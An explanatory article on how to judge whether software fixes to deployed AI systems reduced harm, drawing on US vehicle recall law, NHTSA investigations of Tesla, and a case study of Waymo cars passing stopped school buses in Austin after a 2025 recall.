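# How to verify that a software fix to a deployed AI system reduced harm

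## What does it mean for a safety fix to have worked?

Developers keep changing AI systems after release. For example, a robotaxi company may change how its cars behave around cyclists, or a chatbot company may change how its model answers people in distress. When a change addresses a danger discovered in use, the company usually announces that it has found the problem and released an update that solves it. But showing that the update reduced harm requires evidence from after the update was released.

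The longest experience with this question comes from motor vehicles. US law requires manufacturers to fix dangerous faults, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate whether a fix was good enough. It did so for driving software after Tesla recalled its Autopilot system. In November 2026, it began to examine whether an update had stopped Waymo's driverless cars from passing stopped school buses, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Much of the vocabulary for discussing safety fixes also comes from vehicle law.

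### The basic terms

A safety defect is a fault in a product, including its software, that creates an unreasonable risk of harm. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury when an accident happens, so a vehicle does not have to be free of all risk. NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for owners, lists a steering component that suddenly breaks as a safety defect, but not a faulty radio. NHTSA applies the same test whether the fault is mechanical, electrical or in the software.

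The remedy is the change a manufacturer or developer makes to remove the defect. Vehicle law allows a repair, a replacement or a refund, but for an AI system the remedy is nearly always a software update. A recall is the formal process by which a manufacturer reports a safety defect to the regulator and remedies it. It doesn't require the vehicle to return to a garage, and many recalls are now carried out by over-the-air update, which is new software sent to the vehicle wirelessly. Edmunds' *How automakers are making recalls easier* counted 12 recalls for the 2023 Tesla Model Y and found that at least half listed such an update as the solution. In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) explains that an update is a recall if it corrects a safety problem, but not if it improves a feature that was already reasonably safe.

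An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions and needs no human driver, while a driver assistance system steers and controls speed but must be supervised by one. This difference affects both the danger and the evidence available about crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which requires companies to report certain crashes, warns that cars with driver assistance mostly belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. Automated driving systems tend to record far more data, and their crash reports are generally faster and more detailed.

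### Five claims that sound like one

"We fixed it" can mean any of the following:

1. The affected systems now run the update.
2. The system now behaves correctly in the situation where it failed.
3. Incidents of the targeted kind have become rarer per opportunity.
4. Injuries, or whatever other harm those incidents caused, have fallen.
5. The update has brought no new harm.

A fix can be installed on every system without changing the behaviour it was meant to correct. In a hypothetical case, a company runs a thousand driverless cars that, when turning right across a bicycle lane, sometimes cut off a cyclist riding alongside. The company installs an update on every car, but on a test track the cars still turn across a dummy cyclist. The engineers had extended the distance at which the sensors detect a bicycle, but the fault was in the software's estimate of the bicycle's speed.

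A second update corrects the estimate, and the cars now yield on every track run. But they cut off cyclists on the streets as often as before, because the test dummy travels at 15 kilometres an hour and most of the real incidents involve electric bicycles going nearly twice as fast.

The engineers then extend the correction to faster bicycles, and cut-offs become half as common per turn. Injuries per turn do not fall, because the correction eliminated only incidents in which the cyclist just had to brake. Incidents that put people in hospital are as common per turn as before.

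The fourth update is the first to reduce injuries to cyclists, but it makes the cars brake hard for anything that moves in the bicycle lane, and drivers behind have started rear-ending them. Smith cites a real case from aviation, Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which he says showed that a software fix for a hardware problem can introduce new problems.

A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false, so each needs its own evidence. For example, if the cars took the turn more slowly, they might cut off just as many cyclists but injure fewer of them.

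The evidence that a recall remedy has been installed is the completion rate, the share of recalled vehicles that have received it. The U.S. Code requires NHTSA to publish completion rates every year, and NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* links to the annual figures and an interactive dashboard of them. The page lists no corresponding series on whether the remedies worked. NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) treats that as a separate matter and says the agency may review and investigate whether a repair "appropriately addresses the safety risk created by the defect".

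The emphasis on completion made sense when a remedy meant a new part, because owners have no legal duty to bring a car in and the main difficulty was getting the part fitted. Over-the-air updates largely remove that difficulty. Smith expects their completion rates to approach 100 percent and rightly counts this as a large gain, but a rate that is nearly always close to 100 percent cannot distinguish good remedies from bad ones. A high rate may not even mean that the remedy is finished. According to NHTSA's letter on a Waymo recall over flooded roads, all affected vehicles had received an interim update by 20 April 2026, but the remedy itself was still under development.

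### Putting numbers on it

The claim that incidents became rarer per opportunity is the one best suited to arithmetic, and it needs four quantities. Suppose the invented company had 1,000 cars on the road in the three months before the update that halved the cut-offs, and 2,000 in the three months after. It recorded 40 cut-offs in each period.

- Exposure is the number of opportunities for the defect to appear, here right turns with a cyclist alongside. At 200 such turns per car: 1,000 × 200 = 200,000 before, and 2,000 × 200 = 400,000 after.
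- The incident rate is incidents divided by exposure: 40 ÷ 200,000 = 2 per 10,000 turns before, and 40 ÷ 400,000 = 1 per 10,000 after.
- The rate ratio is the rate after the remedy divided by the rate before it: 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5.
- Remedy effectiveness is the proportion by which the remedy lowers the rate, or one minus the rate ratio: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 50 percent.

After the fix, the cars were half as likely to cut off a cyclist on each turn, but they made twice as many turns, so a newspaper could truthfully report that they cut off as many cyclists as before.

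The percentage drop in a fleet's incident rate is the completion rate (the share of cars that get the fix) multiplied by the remedy's effectiveness (the share of failures it prevents in those cars). If a garage recall reaches 60 percent of cars with a part that prevents 90 percent of failures, the rate falls by 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent, provided that the repaired cars are otherwise like the rest. An over-the-air update that reaches every car but prevents only 20 percent of failures lowers the rate by 20 percent.

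*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) evaluates a learned system that sets speed limits on a road to warn drivers of congestion ahead. The system was a new installation rather than a fix, but the same calculation applies. Under the conditions that activate the system, crashes fell from 18.4 a month the year before it was installed to 15.8 a month with it running. The rate ratio is 15.8 ÷ 18.4, or about 0.86, so the system was about 14 percent effective if it caused the whole change. Measuring exposure in months is crude, since more cars may use the road in some months than in others. Under the conditions that leave the system inactive, crashes rose by 12 percent over the same two years, so something besides the system was evidently affecting the number of crashes.

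Whether a fix appears to have worked can depend on how exposure to the hazard is measured. Miles driven are the usual measure for cars, but a car can drive many miles without encountering a cyclist at a turn. Waymo's interim update for flooded roads tightened the weather limits on where and when its cars could operate, and revised their maps. Changes like these work mainly by keeping cars away from floodwater. Incidents per mile could therefore fall steeply even if a car that encounters a flooded road is just as likely to drive into it as before. Passengers would still be safer, but only the rate of incidents per flooded road encountered would show whether the driving had improved.

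Exposure data are often missing. Companies that report crashes under the Standing General Order do not have to say how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and NHTSA cautions that it has not adjusted the crash counts for either. Outsiders have to get those figures elsewhere. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance for driverless cars, compares 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas with mileage derived from Waymo's own published milestones.

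### Why software that learns is harder to check than a bolt

When a wheel bolt cracks because the steel is too weak, an engineer can find the cause, specify stronger steel and test the new bolt until it breaks. A car with the new bolt no longer has the old fault, and the engineer can learn a lot about a batch of bolts by testing one of them. Manufacturers sometimes get this wrong, but an inspector can at least look at the part.

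A learned system gets much of its behaviour from training on data, not from rules engineers write for each situation, and it may fail in a given situation only some of the time. Before the fix, the invented cars handled the turn correctly 9,998 times in 10,000, so watching one car do it properly is almost no evidence that the fix worked. Even 100 successful track runs would be weak evidence, because an unrepaired car would pass all 100 about 98 percent of the time if the old failure rate held on the track.

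The failure rate also varies with the situation. A rate of 2 in 10,000 is an average over different light conditions, bicycle speeds and lane widths. The rate may be close to zero in most of those conditions and alarmingly high in a few. If a fleet moves to a city with more electric bicycles, its average will change even though the software is the same.

The software also changes often. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* describes a recall that covered releases from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the 5 November release, a span of eleven weeks. The Waymo crash reports used in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* list three software versions in less than a year. If an investigator needs six months of driving to judge an update, the cars may have stopped using it by then. The later version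 may have kept the fix or weakened it, and the earlier data cannot show which.

### When harm is too rare to count

The harms that matter most often have the fewest cases, and NHTSA's method for deciding what to investigate almost guarantees this. The agency scores a possible defect on a grid of severity against frequency, which is measured as a rate adjusted for the period covered. In the generic version that NHTSA published, a hazard that can kill and gives the driver little or no warning reaches the red zone at the second of five frequency levels, while a hazard that causes only minor injuries never reaches it. This policy is sensible because regulators shouldn't wait for many deaths before acting. But it also means that a regulator may demand a remedy when few injuries are on record, which leaves little data for judging whether the remedy worked.

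Suppose that one in a hundred times a vehicle cuts off a cyclist, the cyclist is injured. Forty cut-offs in three months would then cause 0.4 injuries on average, and about two in three such periods would pass without an injury even if the company changed nothing. The absence of injuries in the three months after an update is therefore very weak evidence that the update reduced harm.

Investigators therefore turn to substitute outcomes, which are events that are more common than the harm and that they believe correlate with it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's first investigation of that behaviour, describes the problem as traffic safety violations. Forty cut-offs are a much better basis for comparison than 0.4 injuries, and they accumulate before the software has changed too many times. But each kind of substitute has its own weakness.

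Traffic citations come from outside the company, so they are hard for it to manipulate, but they are issued only when a police officer or camera observes the offence. Adding cameras therefore raises the count even if the driving stays the same. Citations are also a poor measure of danger, because passing a stop sign at walking pace on an empty street is the same offence as passing it at speed in front of a child.

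Near misses with cyclists provide more information, because the car's sensors can record its distance and speed. But someone has to decide what counts as near. If the threshold is one metre, an update that makes cars pass at 1.1 metres eliminates near misses by that definition but leaves cyclists hardly any safer. The company whose fix is being evaluated also usually owns the recordings.

Test failures are available before release, and the tester knows the exposure exactly. But they cover only the situations somebody thought to test, and the engineers may have tuned the update on those same situations.

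All three assume a stable link between the substitute and the harm, but the update itself can change that link. Before the invented company halved its cut-offs, one in a hundred injured someone. The update removed the gentle half and left the violent ones, so afterwards one in fifty did. An analyst who multiplied the new number of cut-offs by the old injury risk would conclude that the update had halved injuries per turn, when it had prevented none.

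## Who has to show that a vehicle recall remedy works?

US recall law does not make anyone responsible for collecting evidence on whether a remedy worked. The U.S. Code requires a manufacturer to remedy a safety defect free of charge and to repair it adequately within a reasonable time. But neither the statute nor NHTSA's recall regulation requires the manufacturer to prove that the remedy works, before or after release. NHTSA does not have to prove it either. The agency can investigate a remedy it has reason to doubt, but it must then show that the remedy falls short.

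### From the defect report to the completion figures

A recall usually begins when the manufacturer files a defect report under 49 CFR Part 573, which it must do within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about the defect. According to NHTSA, the manufacturer must explain in the report how and when it found the defect, which vehicles are affected, how dangerous the defect is and how it plans to remedy the defect. NHTSA's recall specialists check that the report is complete and publish it, and the manufacturer must notify owners within 60 days of filing.

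The manufacturer chooses the remedy and has to describe it in the report, but does not have to supply test results or estimate how many incidents the remedy will prevent.

Congress ordered an audit of this system after the recalls of Takata airbags, which could spray metal fragments at drivers and passengers. The resulting report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), *NHTSA’s Management of Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls Lacks Adequate Processes and Oversight* (2018), found that NHTSA generally did not question a manufacturer's chosen remedy unless it had reason to think the remedy was inadequate.

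The auditors randomly sampled 94 of the 1,384 recalls of light passenger vehicles between 2012 and 2016. Ten files lacked at least one remedy document that the law requires. In one recall, of 6,146 vehicles that could lose engine coolant and catch fire, NHTSA never received the repair instructions for dealers. NHTSA's policy required an engineer to review the repair instructions in high- and medium-priority recalls. But a contractor who was not an engineer assigned the priorities, and the responsible manager said that they reflected how much outside attention a recall attracted. A dangerous defect that the press had missed could therefore get a remedy that no NHTSA engineer had reviewed.

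Once owners know that the remedy is available, the manufacturer reports its completion figures to NHTSA for at least six quarters. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026) shows that Tesla had remedied 375,713 of the 376,241 cars it recalled for loss of power steering, or 99.9 percent. The report form also has columns for owners the manufacturer could not reach and for scrapped, stolen or exported vehicles. It has no column for incidents in which a remedied vehicle had the problem that the recall was meant to fix.

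NHTSA does not routinely check even these figures. Manufacturers told DOT OIG that they gathered the counts from dealers and typed them in by hand, and an official at one company said this had caused errors. NHTSA had the legal power to verify the counts but no procedure to do it. It replied that it should not divert resources to checking manufacturers' information without a reason to question it, because manufacturers certify themselves under the law and face civil and criminal penalties for false information.

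That is a fair answer for over-the-air updates, where the manufacturer's servers can log each installation. It is less convincing as a general principle, because Takata falsified its test data from 2000 onwards and did not plead guilty to fraud until 2017. The auditors also found that the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which oversees recalls of consumer goods, did more than the vehicle regulator. Its investigators made visits to verify companies' information in roughly 60 percent of recalls. Before closing a recall, they could also assess incidents that had happened since it began.

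### How doubt about a remedy reaches NHTSA

Because nobody routinely reports on effectiveness, NHTSA depends on signs that a remedy has failed. Many come from owners, who by 2020 were sending NHTSA more than 6,000 complaints a month on all subjects. Manufacturers must also send quarterly "early warning" data, which include death and injury claims, warranty claims and reports from dealers. Lawsuits, news stories and whistleblowers provide further leads.

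Between 2012 and 2016, NHTSA's staff identified 24 possible safety problems with the remedies in passenger vehicle recalls. Complaints led the staff to 18 of these problems, and their own concerns about a recall led them to only two. Relying on complaints works reasonably well for a brake light, since an owner can see that it has failed again after the repair. It works less well for a driverless taxi, because its owner is the manufacturer or its partner and its passengers may not know about the recall.

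Staff proposed investigating five of the 24 problems, and their managers turned down all five. The case with the best evidence concerned rear axles that could break. In April 2015 an owner complained that an axle had failed after the recall repair and caused a rollover crash. NHTSA had already reviewed 40 similar complaints, and managers had told staff not to act on more unless they saw something "dramatic". The agency's test centre then inspected 22 repaired vehicles and found compromised axles in six. NHTSA still did not open an investigation, and DOT OIG could find no record of why. Twenty-two vehicles are too few to estimate the failure rate among all repaired vehicles. But the inspection checked the remedy directly, which no completion report does, and the result was bad enough to justify a larger inspection.

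NHTSA opened seven other investigations into remedies during those five years, compared with 1,384 recalls. Complaints prompted four, and outside experts' reports or discussions with the manufacturer prompted the other three.

### What a recall query can do

A recall query is NHTSA's formal investigation into whether a recall's remedy or scope (the vehicles it covers) was adequate. NHTSA publishes a document setting out the questions, then usually sends the manufacturer an information request, which is a letter with numbered questions and a deadline.

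The agency sends the same kind of letter in ordinary defect investigations. For example, NHTSA (2025) wrote to Tesla on 16 January 2025 about Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets an owner move a car remotely with a phone app. The answers were due on 28 February, but NHTSA gave Tesla another month for at least one of them.

These letters have legal force. *Q & A about Q's*, an analysis by the consultancy Stout, quotes provisions that let the agency demand answers under oath, hold hearings and subpoena witnesses and records. A manufacturer that does not comply is liable for a civil penalty for each day the violation continues. The daily maximum per violation was $7,000 in 2015 and had risen to $21,000 by the 2018 audit.

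A query can end without action, or the manufacturer can agree to a new or wider recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA may hold a hearing under the U.S. Code on whether the manufacturer has met its remedy obligations, and any interested person may petition for one. If NHTSA decides that the manufacturer has not reasonably met them, it must order specific action. A manufacturer that fails to repair a vehicle adequately within a reasonable time must replace it or refund the price, less depreciation. These powers are strong, but NHTSA first needs evidence that the remedy is bad.

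In 2015 Fiat Chrysler admitted, among other violations, that it had failed to provide an adequate and timely remedy for defective vehicles. It accepted a settlement with a $105 million penalty and extra reporting duties. It then filed 36 reports, which dealt with recall completion rates and the difficulty of raising them. When DOT OIG asked what feedback NHTSA had given, NHTSA could produce written comments on only one report.

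Recall queries are rare. Stout counted 67 in NHTSA's records involving the main car makers from 2000 to mid-2015. NHTSA opened 53 of them by the end of 2008, about six a year, and 14 in the next six and a half years, about two a year. Stout concluded that NHTSA was scrutinising recalls more, but by this measure it was scrutinising them less.

Stout counted the queries NHTSA opened but not their outcomes, so its figures cannot show how often a query led to a new or wider recall. In one case, NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2013 into the scope of a 2009 brake-light recall, and the manufacturer eventually extended the recall from 8,012 vehicles to 2.4 million. But complaints had begun in February 2009, a month after the original recall, and 197 had arrived before NHTSA acted.

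The agency's investigation into the scope of Honda's first Takata recalls went worse. NHTSA was right to question the scope, but it accepted the answer of Takata, the company with the most to lose. It opened the investigation in November 2009 and closed it six months later, after Takata said that the fault affected a limited number of airbag inflators sold only to Honda. By January 2018, the Takata recalls covered 37 million vehicles.

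Queries are also slow. A second audit, DOT OIG's *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that NHTSA aimed to finish a recall query in 120 days, but the queries in the audit's sample from 2018 and 2019 had been open for 488 days on average. Some of the investigations in that sample were still unfinished, so the final average may well have been higher.

The 2023 audit found that NHTSA had made improvements since 2016, reorganising its defects office, modernising some of its databases and increasing the staff in its main divisions from 54 to 88. But 22 of the 24 investigation files from 2018 and 2019 that the auditors could check lacked documents, and staff had not followed written procedures in any of the eight investigations sampled from 2021. All twelve of DOT OIG's recommendations were still open when it published the audit.

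Two recall queries that NHTSA closed on 11 May 2026 suggest that speed remains a problem. One, about coolant heaters in electric vehicles, had been open for 823 days (NHTSA, 2026). The other, about vehicles that lost power braking or steering assistance after a recall inspection, had been open for 804 days (NHTSA, 2026). Both took more than six times the target, though two cases do not establish an average.

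DOT OIG also noted that the defects office measures its success partly by how many vehicles manufacturers recall each year. This is a poor measure of whether remedies work, because the count rises when a remedy fails and the manufacturer has to recall the same cars again.

### What closing an investigation means

NHTSA may close an investigation after a software update without having found that the update works. Three Tesla investigations that it closed in 2026 show why the agency's stated reasons need checking.

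The first concerned Actually Smart Summon, which Tesla intends for car parks and private property. Among an estimated 2.6 million cars with the feature, NHTSA (2026) counted 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, and no injuries. Most impacts were with parking gates, parked cars and short bollards. Tesla released six over-the-air updates during the investigation, the first two a day before NHTSA sent its questions.

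Four of the updates improved how the cars detected blocked cameras, which NHTSA had linked to two crashes in snowy car parks. The other two improved how the cars recognised gates and other objects, which were involved in far more of the crashes. NHTSA confirmed that owners had received all six updates but did not report whether crashes became rarer afterwards.

The headline of Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) could suggest that the agency closed the probe because of the updates, but the article also reported the actual reason, which was that incidents were infrequent and minor. That reason would have applied even if the updates had done nothing.

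NHTSA had much of what it needed to better assess whether the updates worked. Five of the six updates came out between 15 January and 6 February 2025, and the agency knew that owners had used the feature millions of times. With the number of sessions and incidents before and after those dates, it could have calculated a rate ratio. The closing document gives only totals, so the effectiveness of the updates remains unknown, though further analysis may not be a sensible use of a regulator's time when the damage is as minor as dented bumpers.

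The second investigation dealt with "phantom braking", in which Teslas slowed suddenly for no visible reason while adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driver assistance system was engaged. NHTSA (2026) identified reports involving about 25,900 vehicles but no collisions. In February and March 2022, Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem. Drivers reported 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

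These figures at least measure incidents, and they are consistent with a remedy that worked. But NHTSA noted that complaints had coincided with publicity, including an earlier recall and the opening of the investigation. The closing document has no annual counts for 2022 and 2023, so it does not show whether reports dropped soon after the updates or declined as press coverage did. NHTSA closed the case partly because reports had dwindled and partly because of "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers".

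The third investigation concerned the power-steering defect behind the recall of 376,241 cars. NHTSA opened the advanced stage in February 2024 and closed it on 25 June 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The defect could damage a circuit board and leave the driver without steering assistance. According to Tesla, this could happen only when the car came to a stop. Tesla began sending out the corrective software on 19 October 2023, more than a year before it filed the recall in early 2025, so nearly all the cars had already received the remedy by then.

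News reports gave two reasons for the closure. Reuters, in *US safety agency ends probe into Tesla EVs*, and Quartz both reported that NHTSA closed the case because of Tesla's recall. The Chinese outlet 界面新闻 (Jiemian News), in *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026), reported that NHTSA's analysis had found a clear fall in complaints after the update, and that the agency would keep monitoring the remedy.

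A recall shows only that the manufacturer has accepted that there is a defect and offered a remedy. A fall in complaints over more than two and a half years is evidence about whether the remedy worked, because owners would probably have noticed if the update had failed badly.

Even so, we can't tell from the fall in complaints how much of the improvement came from the update. Earlier in the case, NHTSA had recorded that some owners regained steering assistance by restarting the car, but the fault kept returning until a garage replaced the steering rack. Each replacement took a failed part off the road. If the weakest circuit boards failed first, complaints would have declined somewhat even without the update.

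A defect investigation is meant to establish whether there is a defect that the manufacturer should recall, so NHTSA can close it once a recall settles that question. The agency can then open a separate recall query to examine whether the remedy works, as it did with Tesla's Autopilot recall after closing the original investigation. Without such a query, the agency may not formally examine the problem again.

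### How UN and British rules differ

UN Regulation No. 156, which the European Union and Japan apply but the United States does not, gives regulators a role before an update goes out. A manufacturer must have an audited system for managing software updates and renew its certificate at least every three years. It must record each update and assess whether the update affects any function that the authorities approved when they allowed the model on sale. If the update could affect compliance with that approval, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing it.

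This would catch some faults that the US system leaves the manufacturer to find. But the authority checks whether the updated vehicle still meets the technical rules, and an update can pass that check without preventing the incidents that prompted it. The regulation does not require the manufacturer to count those incidents afterwards.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts more emphasis on how vehicles perform on the road. Each authorised self-driving vehicle must have a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The government must monitor the general performance of these vehicles, assess it against published safety principles and report on it every year. The principles must be designed to make the vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can demand information, impose fines, and change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation.

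The Act therefore gives someone an ongoing duty to examine outcomes, which US recall law does not. But that duty covers general performance, and a fleet can be safer than human drivers overall while a particular defect persists. An annual report would show whether an update had worked only if the government also required companies to record the incidents the update targeted, the situations in which they could have occurred, and the software version each vehicle was running.

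## Did Waymo's update stop its cars passing school buses?

Waymo's update did not stop its cars passing school buses. News reports and federal investigators give dates for seven cases in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after the company updated every affected vehicle. Such cases seem to have become rarer during 2026, but the first two months after the update show no clear improvement, and the figures needed to measure its effect are confidential.

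### The fault Waymo reported

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars sometimes stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

The fault came from two parts of the software working together. One part keeps Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The other predicts what other road users intend to do, and a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it does so. After that change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off to clear the road and passed the bus. The first part was older than the release, but Waymo says the fault appeared only with the new prediction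 method.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and continued before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. In October, Waymo's engineers identified the cause while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the fix, a car no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals.

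Waymo filed its recall after it had deployed the fix. NHTSA had opened its investigation, PE25013, on 17 October because of a video from Atlanta. In an email of 24 November, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked whether Waymo had developed a suitable fix and whether it planned to file a recall. Waymo filed one on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so the completion rate was 100 percent from the first day.

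The November release also contained other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which Waymo did not describe in its recall report. Even if violations had stopped the next day, an outsider could not have told whether that was because Waymo had diagnosed the fault correctly or because of the other changes.

### What the school records show

Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses to record drivers who ignore the stop arm, but it missed Waymo's violations at first. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes a district police official saying that no bus driver had reported them and that staff found them by reviewing footage after the Atlanta case. Los Angeles schools told Education Week that they had no documented incidents, but Austin could have said the same in September 2025.

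News reports have given Austin totals of 19, 20, 22, 23 and 24, mostly because they were written at different times. These are the violations grouped by what software the cars had:

| Period | Austin violations | Software on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | Earlier releases, then the faulty one, which reached most cars in mid-September |
| 6 to 17 November 2025 | 5 | A mixture, because Waymo was installing the fix in stages |
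| 18 November to 31 December 2025 | 4 | The fix on every affected car |
| 1 January to 31 March 2026 | 3 | The fix, plus any later changes |

The first 19 violations come from the district's videos, which run from the first day of school to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The next was on 1 December, and Particle.news' *Austin Schools Report New Waymo Bus Violations Despite Recall* lists four more, on 11, 12 and 19 December and 12 January. The total of 24 matches the district's own count in mid-January and the roughly $7,200 in fines that Particle.news reported, at $300 per ticket.

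The total of 22 comes from the local television station KXAN, which counted videos, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* (2026). The figure of 23 appeared in late January in Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) and was probably a little out of date. Two more violations followed, on 14 January and 25 March. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports the 25 March violation.

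The five violations between 6 and 17 November have caused the most confusion, but they are not good evidence that the fix failed. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about software updates it had made. The district's lawyers replied in a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that five violations had happened since then and that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". The last of the five was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the fix, so any of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The district still had good reason to feel misled, because Waymo sent its letter on the day the installation began.

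The five violations could have been useful evidence if Waymo had published which software each car was running. A staged rollout, in which part of a fleet gets an update first, leaves the other cars as a comparison group. If half of the driving near Austin's school buses in those days was on the new software, and the update made no difference, the chance that all five violations would involve cars with the old software is one in 32. That result would have been a fairly encouraging sign, while three or four violations by updated cars would have been an early warning.

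The first violation that clearly happened after the remedy was on 1 December. A district police official quoted in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* said the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed it.

The district calculated that Waymo's cars had averaged 1.5 violations a week up to mid-November. From 18 November to 14 January there were six in just over eight weeks, or about 0.7 a week. But school buses did not run during the Thanksgiving and winter holidays. Leaving out three weeks for holidays gives a little over one violation a week, and with so few cases the difference from 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

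Only one violation is publicly dated to the ten weeks after 14 January. If the public record is complete, most of the improvement came at least two months after the update. That would make later changes to the software or to Waymo's operations a more likely explanation than the update. But the record may well be incomplete, since reporters lose interest in a story after many similar videos. Waymo has also not published how often its Austin cars encountered a stopped school bus in either period.

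### Evidence of other causes

Some violations cannot have come from the fault that Waymo recalled. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations between May and December 2025, according to Spotlight South Cobb News' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. Waymo says the recalled fault began with the 20 August release, so a violation in May must have had another cause. The schools have not published a date for each case, so it is unclear how many of the six happened before that release. Blad reported that the Atlanta total had risen to nine by late January. The additional three probably happened after the fix, unless the schools found them in older footage.

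The Atlanta video that prompted NHTSA's investigation also fits the recalled fault poorly. As NHTSA described it, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo told KXAN that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, a fix that makes a car wait when it detects active signals would not have helped.

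The Austin records suggest the same. The district's cameras caught Waymo cars passing school buses from the first week of school in August, several weeks before most of the fleet had the faulty release. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so Waymo left out at least seven, although the district had sent it the full list.

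KXAN's videos show several kinds of mistake. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, which carries KXAN's story, reports that some cars stopped briefly and then went around the bus, as described in the recall. Others never stopped, and still others drove past the first of the bus's two stop arms, stopped abruptly beside the bus and then passed the second. The cars that never stopped are unlikely to have waited and then decided that they were in the way.

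The investigation was also wider than the recall. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo about every case in which a car passed an extended stop arm or a bus that was loading or unloading passengers, preparing to do so or just finishing. The recall addressed only cars moving off again after stopping or slowing. An incident can therefore count against Waymo in the investigation even if the remedy was never meant to prevent it.

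### The joint test in Austin

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the testing lasted four hours and that the district's staff did whatever Waymo's officials asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," Hafezizadeh said. The violations of 11, 12 and 19 December fit that description.

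Waymo and the district have not published results from the session, and it may not have been a pass-or-fail test. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the district on "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Different bus models have different lights, so the session looks like an attempt to improve how the cars recognise an active signal. That would make sense if Waymo suspected that recognition was part of the problem, which would be a separate cause from the one in the recall.

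A clean result from two cars in a parking lot for four hours would not have proved much anyway. In January, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, wrote that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means at least 2,000, the one or two violations a week that schools were recording in the autumn were at most about one in a thousand encounters. Even if cameras missed several violations for each one they caught, the two cars could easily have committed none without the fix.

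### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The best-documented violation after the fix happened on 12 January 2026. Later that month, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, opened an inquiry into the Austin cases. Its preliminary account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

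Shortly before 8 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, which has no central divider. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo asked a remote assistant, a person who can advise a driverless car from a distance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. No one was hit.

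The car stopped and stayed stopped, as it was supposed to after the November fix, but then acted on a wrong answer from a human assistant. The fix could not have prevented this, because it changed how the software weighs waiting against clearing the way. However, the software apparently could not determine whether the bus's signals were on, even in good light with the bus in front of it, and this gave the assistant the chance to make the mistake.

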